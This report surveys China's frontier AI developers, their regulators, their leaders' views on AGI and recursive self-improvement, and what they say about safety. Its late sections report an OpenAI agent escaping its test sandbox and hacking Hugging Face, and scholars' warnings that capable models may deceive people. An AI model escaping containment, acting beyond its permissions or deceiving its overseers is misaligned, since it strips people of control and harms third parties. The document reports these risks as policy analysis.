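# What China's leading AI developers say and do about AGI and long-term safety

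## Who builds frontier AI in China, and who regulates it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. In China, a handful of companies and one large public laboratory train such models. Several of their leaders say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. These developers work under rules that the Chinese state has built up since 2022, chiefly to control what online services show to the public. The rules bind any company that offers a chatbot to people in China. Much of what these companies do about graver dangers is voluntary, and an outsider needs to know roughly how the rules work to tell which actions are voluntary and which are required.

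### The developers

The field has narrowed quickly. In 2025 the expo floor of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), an annual fair and summit in Shanghai, featured more than 100 models. A year later the number had fallen dramatically, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Nine developers now matter most for questions about AGI and its safety. They differ in ownership and in whether they publish their models' weights (the trained parameters). Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, but users can reach a closed one only through a service its owner controls.

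| Developer | Leader | Ownership, late 2026 | Main models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder | Private; founder in control | DeepSeek V and R series | Open |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Tang Jie, founder | Listed in Hong Kong | GLM | Open (GLM-5.2) |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, founder | Private; has applied to list in Hong Kong | Kimi | Open (Kimi K3) |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, founder | Listed in Hong Kong | MiniMax M series | Open (M2, 2025) |
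| Alibaba | Eddie Wu, chief executive | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Qwen | Mixed; newest flagship closed |
| Tencent | Ma Huateng, chief executive | Listed in Hong Kong | Hunyuan | Mixed |
| ByteDance | Liang Rubo, chief executive | Private | Doubao, Seed | Mostly closed |
| Baidu | Robin Li, chief executive | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Ernie | Mixed (Ernie 4.5 open, 2025) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Zhou Bowen, director | Government-supported institute | InternLM | Open |

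DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax are young companies that do little besides AI. The founders of the first three have become public figures, profiled in articles such as CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise* (2026). DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that DeepSeek's founder kept control of the company by leading its first outside funding round himself in June 2026.

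The state's stake in DeepSeek is easy to overstate. A second funding round in October raised about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. A Chinese summary of that reporting, 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), puts the state investors' share of the money at about 27%, compared with 2% in the first round. Graylin had already described the company as "partially state-owned" that summer. But Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that all the second-round investors together hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a single vehicle. If the state investors hold 27% of that vehicle, their second-round stake is a little under 5% of the company.

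Officials also have power over DeepSeek that doesn't depend on owning shares. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, relay reports that authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were screening investors before they could meet the company's leadership, and that some employees had surrendered their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets.

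Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure*). Zhipu trades there as Knowledge Atlas Technology. Its market value passed HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion) in June, days after it made GLM-5.2 open source (Feng, 2026, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*). By early September its value had fallen to $66 billion, according to figures in China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Moonshot also wants to list in Hong Kong, but to get permission it first had to unwind its overseas holding company and become a Chinese company. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* attributes this condition to new demands from Chinese regulators. 香港商報's *【新股最前線】月之暗面據報完成最後一輪融資 估值500億美元 擬明年首季來港上市* (2026) puts Moonshot's valuation at $50 billion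 and reports that it plans to list in the first quarter of 2027.

Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu build models alongside much larger internet businesses. They are less separate from the startups than the table suggests, since Tencent put 10 billion yuan into each of DeepSeek's two rounds, and Tencent and Alibaba both own part of Moonshot. Alibaba's Qwen was the most downloaded family of open models in the world by August 2026, according to China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). In November, however, Alibaba did not release the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. Dayiheng Liu now heads the Qwen language models, after several reorganisations of the team, according to The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen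 LLM Team*.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is unusual among the developers because it both trains its own InternLM models and runs OpenCompass, a large system for testing other developers' models. In the WAIC collection, Triolo describes this position as awkward because the laboratory is at once a developer, a government-supported institute, a commercial operation and a possible judge of its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory has any legal power to demand access to a company's model before release.

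### Safety, security and *anquan*

Chinese officials and companies discuss the dangers of AI using one word, *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". Safety concerns unintended failures, such as an AI agent deleting the wrong files while tidying a company's records. Security means protection against threats, which in Chinese usage include threats to public order and to the Communist Party's control of information. A chatbot that gives an account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown that the Party disapproves of is therefore a security problem, even if the account is accurate.

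Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" for the same Chinese word. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan gave an analysis of AI policy a title that Singer and Sheehan translate as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". If the translation ended in "safety", English readers would take it for a remark about accidents or runaway machines. In practice, regulators have mostly meant security. People close to the regulatory apparatus told Graylin that "safety" there means security and information control. Triolo left the same conference thinking that this had begun to change. Both may be right, though talk at a conference is weaker evidence than the tests that companies have to pass.

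The more serious dangers fall into two groups, misuse risk and loss of control. Misuse risk is harm that people do with a model, for example when a criminal has it write an attack on a hospital's network. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, perhaps because it has copied itself to computers that its operators cannot reach. A company can fight misuse by training the model to refuse certain requests and by closing the accounts of people who keep making them, but closing accounts does not help when the system causes harm that no user asked for.

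### The regulators and the bodies around them

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of public AI services. It began by managing internet content and expanded into cybersecurity, data and algorithms in the early 2020s. Its first AI rules covered recommendation feeds and deepfakes, and required companies to enter their algorithms in a new registry. Singer and Sheehan trace the later system for generative AI back to that registry.

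Several ministries share the field with the CAC:

- The Ministry of Science and Technology led the work on the national AI plan of 2017 and has since lost ground.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, has gained it. On the 2023 rules for generative AI its signature comes second, after the CAC's and ahead of five other bodies, and Chinese officials read such an order as a ranking.
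- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry. In January 2026 it led eight ministries in issuing a guideline on AI in manufacturing.
- The Ministry of Commerce deals with trade and foreign investment.

Chinese regulators can also intervene when an AI company tries to leave the country. In April 2026, a review body led by the commerce ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission ordered Meta and Manus to call off a $2 billion takeover. Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, had already moved its headquarters to Singapore. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) treats the case as proof that the state can coerce even a company that has cut most of its ties to China.

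TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works with the CAC and turned the 2023 rules into requirements that companies can measure themselves against. Meeting these requirements is part of getting a service approved. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research academy, evaluates models. Companies have also signed safety commitments through the AIIA, an AI industry alliance connected with CAICT, but these are promises rather than conditions of approval.

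The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as the Chinese equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute, though its Chinese name uses the more modest term "research network". *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how it was formed. A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about advanced AI since the late 2010s. After the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, Britain and the United States set up safety institutes, and internationally connected Chinese experts worked to create a body that could talk to them. They launched it in February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

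CnAISDA brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council (China's cabinet). It mainly represents China abroad and advises the government at home. CnAISDA does not test models itself, though some of its members do, and it has no regulatory power over developers. Singer and colleagues find its leaders' claim of government backing credible but cannot say what the relationship is. They suspect that officials backed it mostly to gain a seat in international discussions.

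### What a company must do before launch

A company's central legal duty is to get clearance before it offers generative AI to the public in China. This duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The Measures do not apply to a company that trains a model for research or for its own staff and never opens it to the public, however capable the model is.

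The company first assesses itself. According to Sun, it writes a report of more than 100 pages covering where the training data came from, how the model performed on content tests and what the company will do when the model produces forbidden content. The assessment covers 31 risks, which TC260 sorts into five categories: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, infringement of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

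The company then submits its file to the CAC, whose specialised teams carry out checks of their own. Singer and Sheehan describe these audits as strongly focused on whether the model gives acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. The whole procedure goes by the name *bei'an* (备案), or filing. A company that only builds an application on top of a model already on file goes through a separate procedure, *dengji* (登记), or registration. (Sun uses the two English words the other way round, so figures from different authors need some care.)

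The test mostly checks content. It goes further than Chinese censorship of films or books, because the company must account for the model's training data as well as its outputs. Still, a successful filing is good evidence that a chatbot handles questions about Taiwan to the regulator's satisfaction, but poor evidence about whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Graylin found that regulators paid little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and focused far more on content than on loss of control. A developer that tests for these risks and publishes the results is therefore mostly doing something the filing system did not require. The rules have changed since 2024, but every public service must still complete a filing.

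Filing is in effect a licence. A company that skips it or fails it risks fines, removal from app stores or suspension of its service under a revised Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Sun calls it a "survival condition" and argues that it leaves only companies that already conform to state priorities. But the CAC has cleared more services each year, with 64 in 2023, 238 in 2024 and, judging by the total of 748 at the end of 2025, about 446 that year. Another 435 applications had gone through the separate procedure. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials have grown more confident in their ability to control what models say, and that chatbots worry them less than social media does because a bad answer reaches one person, while a viral post reaches millions. The filing process now lets through hundreds of services a year, but it can still shape what companies build, since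 all of them prepare for the same questions.

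## What do the labs' leaders say about AGI?

The companies that go through this filing process aim for much more than an approved chatbot, but the leaders who name AGI as their goal do not all mean the same thing by it. During 2026, these leaders began to talk more about recursive self-improvement (RSI), one way of reaching AGI, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, in a repeating cycle.

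### The goal before 2026

Liang Wenfeng told an interviewer in 2024 that his company, DeepSeek, was aiming for AGI. Qian reports in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that DeepSeek bet internally on three routes to AGI: mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodality (training models on images and sound as well as text).

Zhipu has pursued AGI since it grew out of research at Tsinghua University in 2019. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, argues that AGI is probably achievable if people define it in an "operational and concrete" way, and that it is then a question of time. This forecast is safer than it sounds because Zhipu has developed its own framework for defining AGI and can decide when it has met that definition.

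Zhang has also described the machine he envisions. Engineers would first build a "brain" that can use language, understand images and make judgements about the physical world, then give it "hands and feet" so that it could act, observe the results and modify itself accordingly. He said this just before Zhipu went public, and Qian grants that a sceptic could dismiss it as hype. But Qian found much the same design among university scientists and state-backed institutes, and doubts that coordinated messaging explains the resemblance.

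Eddie Wu of Alibaba went further in September 2025 at Apsara, his company's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou. According to 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026), Wu called AGI only a starting point. He predicted that AI would continue to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, and that ASI would be able to improve itself.

Wu has also argued that a self-improving system needs more than the data people have produced, because that data contains only what they have managed to express. In Qian's account of the argument, AI that works in more physical settings would get the chance to build its own training infrastructure, improve its supply of data and redesign its own architecture. After enough rounds of this, it would surpass what its original training made possible. Alibaba sells computing power, so Wu had a commercial reason to predict enormous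 demand for it, though he may still have meant it.

### The AGI-Next summit

On 10 January 2026, two days after Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong, Zhipu and Tsinghua University hosted the AGI-Next summit in Beijing. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, convened it. The other speakers included Yang Zhilin of Moonshot; Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen; and Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent and spoke by video. DeepSeek sent nobody. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* gives an abridged translation of the talks, and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* has a transcript of the panel.

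Tang said the gap between Chinese and American labs "might still be widening", although some people had concluded that China's open models had overtaken America's. The strongest American models are mostly closed, so a ranking of open models leaves out much of the competition. "We're playing in open source to make ourselves feel good," he told the audience. His admission is more credible because his company had gone public two days earlier, which gave him good reason to claim the opposite.

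Lin estimated that the United States had between ten and a hundred times as much computing power as China. He was equally concerned with how the labs used it. He said OpenAI and its American rivals could devote a huge share of their computing power to research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its own just to meet existing commitments. Lin did see one advantage in scarcity: it forces engineers to design algorithms and infrastructure together, which he thought rich labs have little incentive to do.

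Yao was more optimistic about catching up. He said Chinese teams are confident of reproducing a method within months once somebody has shown that it works, but they hesitate over problems nobody has solved, such as giving models long-term memory or letting them keep learning after training. He blamed this caution on China's economic climate, business environment and culture. He said hardware was another obstacle to taking the lead, above all China's difficulty in making the lithography machines that print advanced chips. When the moderator asked which company was most likely to lead the next big change in method by 2027, Yao named OpenAI.

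Tang responded to the shortage by proposing a different measure of success, "intelligence efficiency", which is the gain in intelligence for each unit of resources spent. He argued that a lab can keep adding data and chips, but that doing so is no longer worthwhile if a billion dollars buys only a tiny improvement. He called brute-force scaling "the dumbest way" to raise the upper limit of intelligence. The argument is reasonable, but it also serves the interests of his company, which cannot buy as many chips as its rivals.

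When the panel turned to AI that trains itself, Yao said this had already begun. He said that Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, wrote 95% of the code for its own project, and that AI systems were starting to help write the software they run on. He expected the change to be gradual. He saw imagination as the obstacle, because researchers had not yet worked out what a self-learning system should achieve. The goal might be to make money reliably by trading or to solve an old scientific problem, but somebody has to specify it before anyone can check whether the system has achieved it.

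Lin suggested that an AI doing AI research might not need much capacity for self-learning, because training a model may become a standardised process. He seems to have meant this as a reason to care more about how well AI understands its users. It also implies that automating an AI lab's work could be easier than the phrase "self-improving AI" suggests, since standardised work is usually automated first.

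Lin also raised safety while explaining what might come after today's training methods. Current models wait for instructions. He imagined a model that responds to its surroundings and decides for itself what to do, and he said this would create a problem of "behavioral safety" that was bigger than content safety. He was "less worried about models saying the wrong thing" than about models doing the wrong thing, and gave the example of one throwing a bomb into a conference hall. The CAC's content tests were not built to find that kind of danger. Lin compared making such models safe to bringing up a child, who needs good values as well as abilities. He still thought self-learning with real autonomy was a critical next step.

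Yang Zhilin spent most of his talk on technical matters, such as how to get more out of each piece of training data. Near the end he quoted a conversation with Kimi, Moonshot's own model, about why people should keep developing AGI. Kimi answered that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that people cannot let fear halt progress. A chatbot's support for AGI is a weak argument for building it, but Yang chose to repeat the answer to an audience of his peers, and it directly states why he thinks the work should continue. The answer also implies that there is something to fear, though Yang did not say what.

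### The "Touch High" plan

Six months later Zhipu was worth about ten times as much as when it listed. On 11 July 2026 Tang sent his staff a letter with the title *巨浪已来* ("The great wave has arrived"), which the press had by the next day. In it he announced a "Touch High" plan that puts AGI research ahead of short-term commercial returns, as TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reports. The plan has four technical priorities, which The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* describes in more detail:

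- **Long tasks.** Models should be able to carry out work that takes many steps over a long period.
- **Autonomous agent systems.** AI assistants should become "digital employees" that debate with one another, work together, review code and allocate resources.
- **Full self-training.** AI systems should create new knowledge by self-play, in which they learn by playing against one another, much as Go programs learned by playing against themselves.
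- **Safety governance.** Constraints on the models should grow stronger as the models become more capable.

The fourth item shows why *anquan* is hard to translate. TechNode renders it as "extreme safety governance" and The Standard as "ultimate security governance". "Safety" looks like the better translation here, because Tang also named mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers, as a major research direction. That research is better suited to checking whether a model that trains itself is still pursuing the goals its developers intended than to keeping a chatbot from discussing Tiananmen.

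The article that broke the story, carried by 凤凰网, introduced the letter with a list of Zhipu's new bets that included long tasks, autonomous agents and self-evolution but left out the fourth priority, safety. An internal letter is easy to write, and Zhipu's choices when it had new money to spend are better evidence of its priorities.

### Recursive self-improvement

Chinese developers had started to discuss self-improving AI in public that spring. Luo Fuli, who leads work on the phone maker Xiaomi's MiMo model, told policymakers and investors in March that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the next twelve months. She said her field had begun to see "an implementable and actionable path" to it. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) presents her remarks alongside Anthropic's. In June, Anthropic said it was edging closer to recursive self-improvement (RSI) and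 asked for the option of a temporary global pause because of the risk of losing control.

In September Zhipu raised 33.5 billion yuan and set aside 60%, about 20 billion yuan ($3 billion), for recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), the company plans to train each new GLM model in an environment that the previous one helped build. The older model would generate and filter training data, with people making only spot checks. Agents would turn real tasks into exercises, attempt them, and write the programs that check the answers. The model would also improve the software that trains and runs it.

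On 17 September, Tang reported progress on the last of these in a post on X that linked to Zhipu's technical blog, according to 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026). He said that in about two weeks, Zhipu's AI had roughly tripled the workload its own serving system could handle on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. "We are still far from recursive self-improvement, but the smallest loop already exists," Tang wrote.

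The AI still depended a great deal on people. Zhipu found that its agents usually got stuck because they did not know why a change had made things worse, and rarely because they could not write code. A full test took hours and might show only that output had fallen by 20%, not why. So the engineers built quick, narrow checks that the agent could run itself to find out whether a calculation was correct, where the time was going, and which option worked best under which conditions. Using these checks, an agent discovered that transfers of stored data were holding up other work that should have run at the same time. The fix cut the time lost from more than 30% to under 1%.

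People also set the goals and reviewed every high-risk change. Tang said the engineer's job had shifted from solving the problem to designing feedback. The loop also made a model cheaper to run, which is different from making it more intelligent, so "the smallest loop" is a fair name for it. Cost and intelligence are still connected, because cheaper serving frees chips for research and because each task an agent completes can become training material for its successor, a point Yicai highlighted from Tang's post.

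Five days later, at the 2026 Apsara conference, Wu estimated that machines now do less than 3% as much thinking as people do, and predicted that they would eventually do more than 1,000 times as much (reported in Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold*). He named recursive self-improvement (RSI) as the route to superintelligence. He described a cycle in which a model would find its own weaknesses from real feedback, design experiments, create data and judge the results, then start again.

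Alibaba offered its Qwen3.8-Max model as evidence. 李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, reports that the model improved itself for more than a month without human participation and completed 33 useful rounds. Its score on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45. Unlike Zhipu's example, this is a real gain in ability. However, the rise came from both RSI and other training techniques, so it is impossible to tell how many of the five points self-improvement contributed.

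The same model also adapted software to a chip it had never encountered and raised output by 96%. In another test, it spent more than 60 hours redesigning part of a chip and reduced its area by 42%. Alibaba was already using RSI to train the next generation of Qwen, according to 浙江日报's *云栖大会，看见AI“智以致用”* (2026).

Alibaba presented the absence of people as an achievement, whereas Tang had been careful to list what people still did. The enthusiasm extended beyond the two companies. That same month, researchers from leading universities and technology firms published a report titled *The Last AI Built by Humans*. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes it as a plan for AI that improves without human intervention.

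By early November Tang was also warning about RSI, the method on which Zhipu has chosen to spend most of its new money. Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, reports that Tang called RSI a critical pathway to AGI and said it could transform research but would also create new risks for human oversight. In the example Tang gave in September, Zhipu's engineers reviewed each high-risk change before it took effect. As AI takes over more of the cycle, there are more changes to review, and a company gains more speed by skipping the review.

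### Human work, or something more?

Many of these statements fit the idea that Chinese labs take AGI to mean software that can do human work. At AGI-Next, Tang said that once AI can complete long tasks, it will have achieved a *gongzhong* (工种), the ordinary Chinese word for an occupation or trade. He also wrote to his staff about digital employees. Lin wanted agents that could take a vague instruction and work on it unattended. This kind of definition suits a company with investors, because customers will pay for work and anyone can check whether it was done.

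Some leaders' ideas of AGI go beyond software. Zhang Peng describes AGI as having hands and feet, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory places interaction with the physical world at the final stage of AGI's development. Yan Junjie of MiniMax says AGI must be multimodal. Lin thought AI might master tasks on a screen within the year, and that the more exciting work of the following three to five years would combine agents with robots.

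Even Tang looked beyond AI that can do a job. He described doing a job as something AI must achieve before it can enter the physical world. He also wanted machines to explain their own behaviour, and thought they might one day be conscious.

Qian suggests that the chip shortage helps explain the interest in robots. If the way to AGI is to automate programming and research, the country with the most chips has a huge advantage, but China's factories and robots matter more if AGI requires experience of the physical world. Chinese scientists were working on embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) long before the United States restricted chip exports, so the shortage cannot be the whole explanation, but it may have made the idea more attractive.

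Later events have weakened part of Qian's argument. She contrasted an American idea of self-improvement, based on code, with a slower Chinese one based on robots and the physical world. But the projects that Zhipu and Alibaba presented in September 2026 mostly involved code, data and chip design, so they look much more like the American idea.

But Qian was right that companies can pursue self-improvement without using the term. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code, but did not mention RSI. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, had already built a system that discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and presented the work as research on agents. By September, at least Zhipu and Alibaba were using the term.

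It is less clear whether the labs take superintelligence as seriously as AGI. Tang sounded doubtful in January. He said that computers can store more than people, write more complicated logic and search faster, and that combining these strengths might produce "so-called 'superintelligence'", perhaps better than humans in certain areas. He hoped that new architectures and continual learning would make machines "just a little bit stronger than humans".

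Yao has been even more down to earth. In June he told a Tencent conference that he wanted to build a lasting AGI organisation in China, according to 华尔街见闻's *姚顺雨首次亮相腾讯大会* (2026). He also described making a large model as a fairly "trivial" matter of getting the infrastructure and data right. He said AI researchers now had a hammer that could hit any nail, and the difficulty was finding good problems to use it on.

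Wu is the obvious counterexample. He named superintelligence as the goal in 2025 and described a method for reaching it in 2026. Qwen4 was in training by September, and Alibaba intends later versions such as Qwen5 to have between 5 and 10 trillion parameters, which it says is meant to move towards superintelligence. The company's capital spending reached about 67.7 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, up 75% from a year earlier. The spending is weaker evidence than the plan that Alibaba is pursuing superintelligence, because the same data centres serve ordinary cloud customers and Alibaba might have built them anyway.

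Wu is less clear about what he means by superintelligence. He told the 2026 conference that intelligence was becoming a commodity produced at scale, and compared the present to the early years of electricity, when the world generated in a year what it now uses in two hours. His figure of 1,000 times human thinking measures only the amount of thinking, and a thousand times as many competent clerks would also do that much without any of them being a superintelligence. His account of RSI goes further, since a model that keeps redesigning itself could become better as well as more plentiful. But the conclusion he drew for business was that the world would need far more models, chips and cloud computing, all of which Alibaba sells, and of the two men it was Tang, who promised less, who warned about human oversight.

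## What do they say about catastrophic risk, and why not more?

Few heads of Chinese AI companies have publicly said anything like Tang's warning about human oversight. More of the warnings have come from their employees, whose best-known warning was mainly about jobs.

### Chen Deli at Wuzhen

DeepSeek's staff seldom appear in public, but in November 2025 the company joined five other Hangzhou technology firms on stage at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The other five sent their founders, while DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli. According to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025), Chen divided the next twenty years into three periods and gave AI companies a different role in each.

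| Period | What Chen expected | Role of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Next 3 to 5 years | A "honeymoon period" in which people solve harder problems with AI's help | "Evangelists" who make the technology widely available |
| 5 to 10 years | AI takes some jobs and unemployment becomes a risk | "Whistle-blowers" who tell the public which jobs and skills are in danger |
| 10 to 20 years | AI replaces human labour widely and may destabilise society | "Guardians" who keep people safe and help rebuild the social order |

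Chen denied that this was alarmist. He argued that in past industrial revolutions people invented tools and supplied all the intelligence themselves, whereas AI can itself become intelligent and may surpass its makers. It might therefore destroy jobs without creating enough new ones. People could be "completely liberated from work", which he thought sounded like a blessing but would deeply challenge the existing order. AI Proem's *China's AI 'Six Dragons' Mapped Out Ambitions and Caution in Wuzhen*, which draws on Chinese media reports, adds that Chen thought AI could replace the vast majority of knowledge workers within 10 to 20 years. He was confident that engineers would solve the technical problems.

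That confidence limits Chen's warning to the damage AI could do to society while working as its makers intended. Neither account has him discussing a model that escapes its operators or helps somebody build a weapon, although a "guardian" might have to deal with both.

Chen's timetable also looks slow beside his employer's plans. In May 2026 Liang told investors at a private meeting that the next problem after agents was continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after its training ends. After that, he expected a "singularity", when a model could do everything people can do and develop its own next version. A transcript leaked in July, and *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) gives a long digest. If Liang's singularity comes within ten years, the companies will need to be guardians while Chen's timetable still has them as evangelists or whistle-blowers.

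The digest sorts Liang's presentation into ten themes, including pricing, open source and computing power, but not safety. The reporters were writing for a business newspaper, so Liang may have said more about danger than they reported.

### Other voices inside the companies

Liu Shengyu, another DeepSeek researcher, writes kernels, the low-level programs that make a model run fast on a chip. In a September 2026 blog post, he predicted that AI would probably match his work within six months to a year. He imagined two futures, either communism, in which everyone's standard of living rises, or the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few companies control the best AI and most people make do with weak versions. Zhang (2026) translates parts of the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

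Liu kept working because he thought other companies' models would improve even if he slowed DeepSeek down. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote. American developers make the same argument about China. Liu made it about American developers, comparing Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

The post drew more than 100,000 views in two days, according to iNews24's *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"* (2026). Liu then wrote that the post was only his personal view and was not meant to attack Anthropic. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it.

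Liu was most afraid of a few companies owning the best AI. Feng Ji, who runs the games studio Game Science, had similarly warned at Wuzhen against too much concentration of technological power. Liu's remedy is to give everyone cheap, open models. That might well spread power more evenly, but it would not help people control a model that no longer followed their instructions, and it would give criminals the same access as everyone else.

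DeepSeek has come closer to discussing control in its technical work. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a recent paper co-written by Liang warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". A line in a technical paper reaches far fewer people than a speech, but it suggests that Liang knows of the problem.

Moonshot has made the most specific statement about misuse. On 24 October 2026 the company said it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, 2026). Moonshot named a danger and said what it had done about it, which is more than Chen or Liu did. But the statement covers only cyberattacks, and it leaves Moonshot free to release a model that matches the most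 dangerous one already available.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged a need for balance. Thorbecke, who takes the remarks from Reuters, calls accelerating the race the wrong answer for both countries. Xu may be right that people take a danger more seriously once they have experienced it, but the first loss of control over an AI system could itself cause serious harm.

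The leaders of MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu have given no comparable warning that was widely noticed. Lin Junyang did worry at AGI-Next about agents doing the wrong thing, but he was a technical lead at Alibaba, not its chief executive. Executives may say more in private than in public. Still, the lack of such a warning from Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, is striking because he has promised superintelligence more plainly than any of the others.

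### Scientists and investors speak more freely

Zhang Hongjiang founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit laboratory, in 2018 and is now a partner at the venture capital firm Source Code Capital. In a September 2026 interview, he said developers should put more energy into testing whether models are reliable and secure than into making them more capable (Yicai Global, *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, 2026).

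Zhang Hongjiang had been alarmed by an incident that July, when an OpenAI agent broke out of its isolated environment during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He was less concerned about the harm than about the fact that nobody had designed the model to be malicious. It had worked out its own course of action without recognising the risks.

He did not think companies or countries would restrain themselves, so he wanted supervision across borders. "National interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival," he said. He admitted this would be harder than supervising nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests show up in satellite images and on seismographs, while AI models are software that companies all over the world are building to make money.

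Two leading figures in CnAISDA have gone further. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the United Nations Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He later said that a superintelligence might see people as people see ants. Andrew Yao warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the American research institute MIRI, collects these remarks. It quotes officials and academics but nobody who runs an AI company, even though MIRI wanted to show that China is willing to cooperate and so had good reason to include a worried founder or chief executive.

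Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, has been thinking about the subject for longer than most. In 2015 he wrote about a machine "superbrain" that could improve itself. He was hopeful about it but allowed that it might turn out to be a devil. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper that named three sources of danger from AGI: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds the paper muddled in places but notes that its categories roughly match those Western researchers had proposed.

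Huang also signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. He has since said it is better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear. He wants as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, but doubts it will happen. His institute has not become a major producer of safety research.

Zhou Bowen is harder to classify, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory also trains models. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should advance equally, following a 45-degree line when one is plotted against the other. Logogram credits his laboratory with much of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities. If Zhou counts as a lab leader, at least one lab leader talks about safety constantly, although he doesn't have to reassure shareholders.

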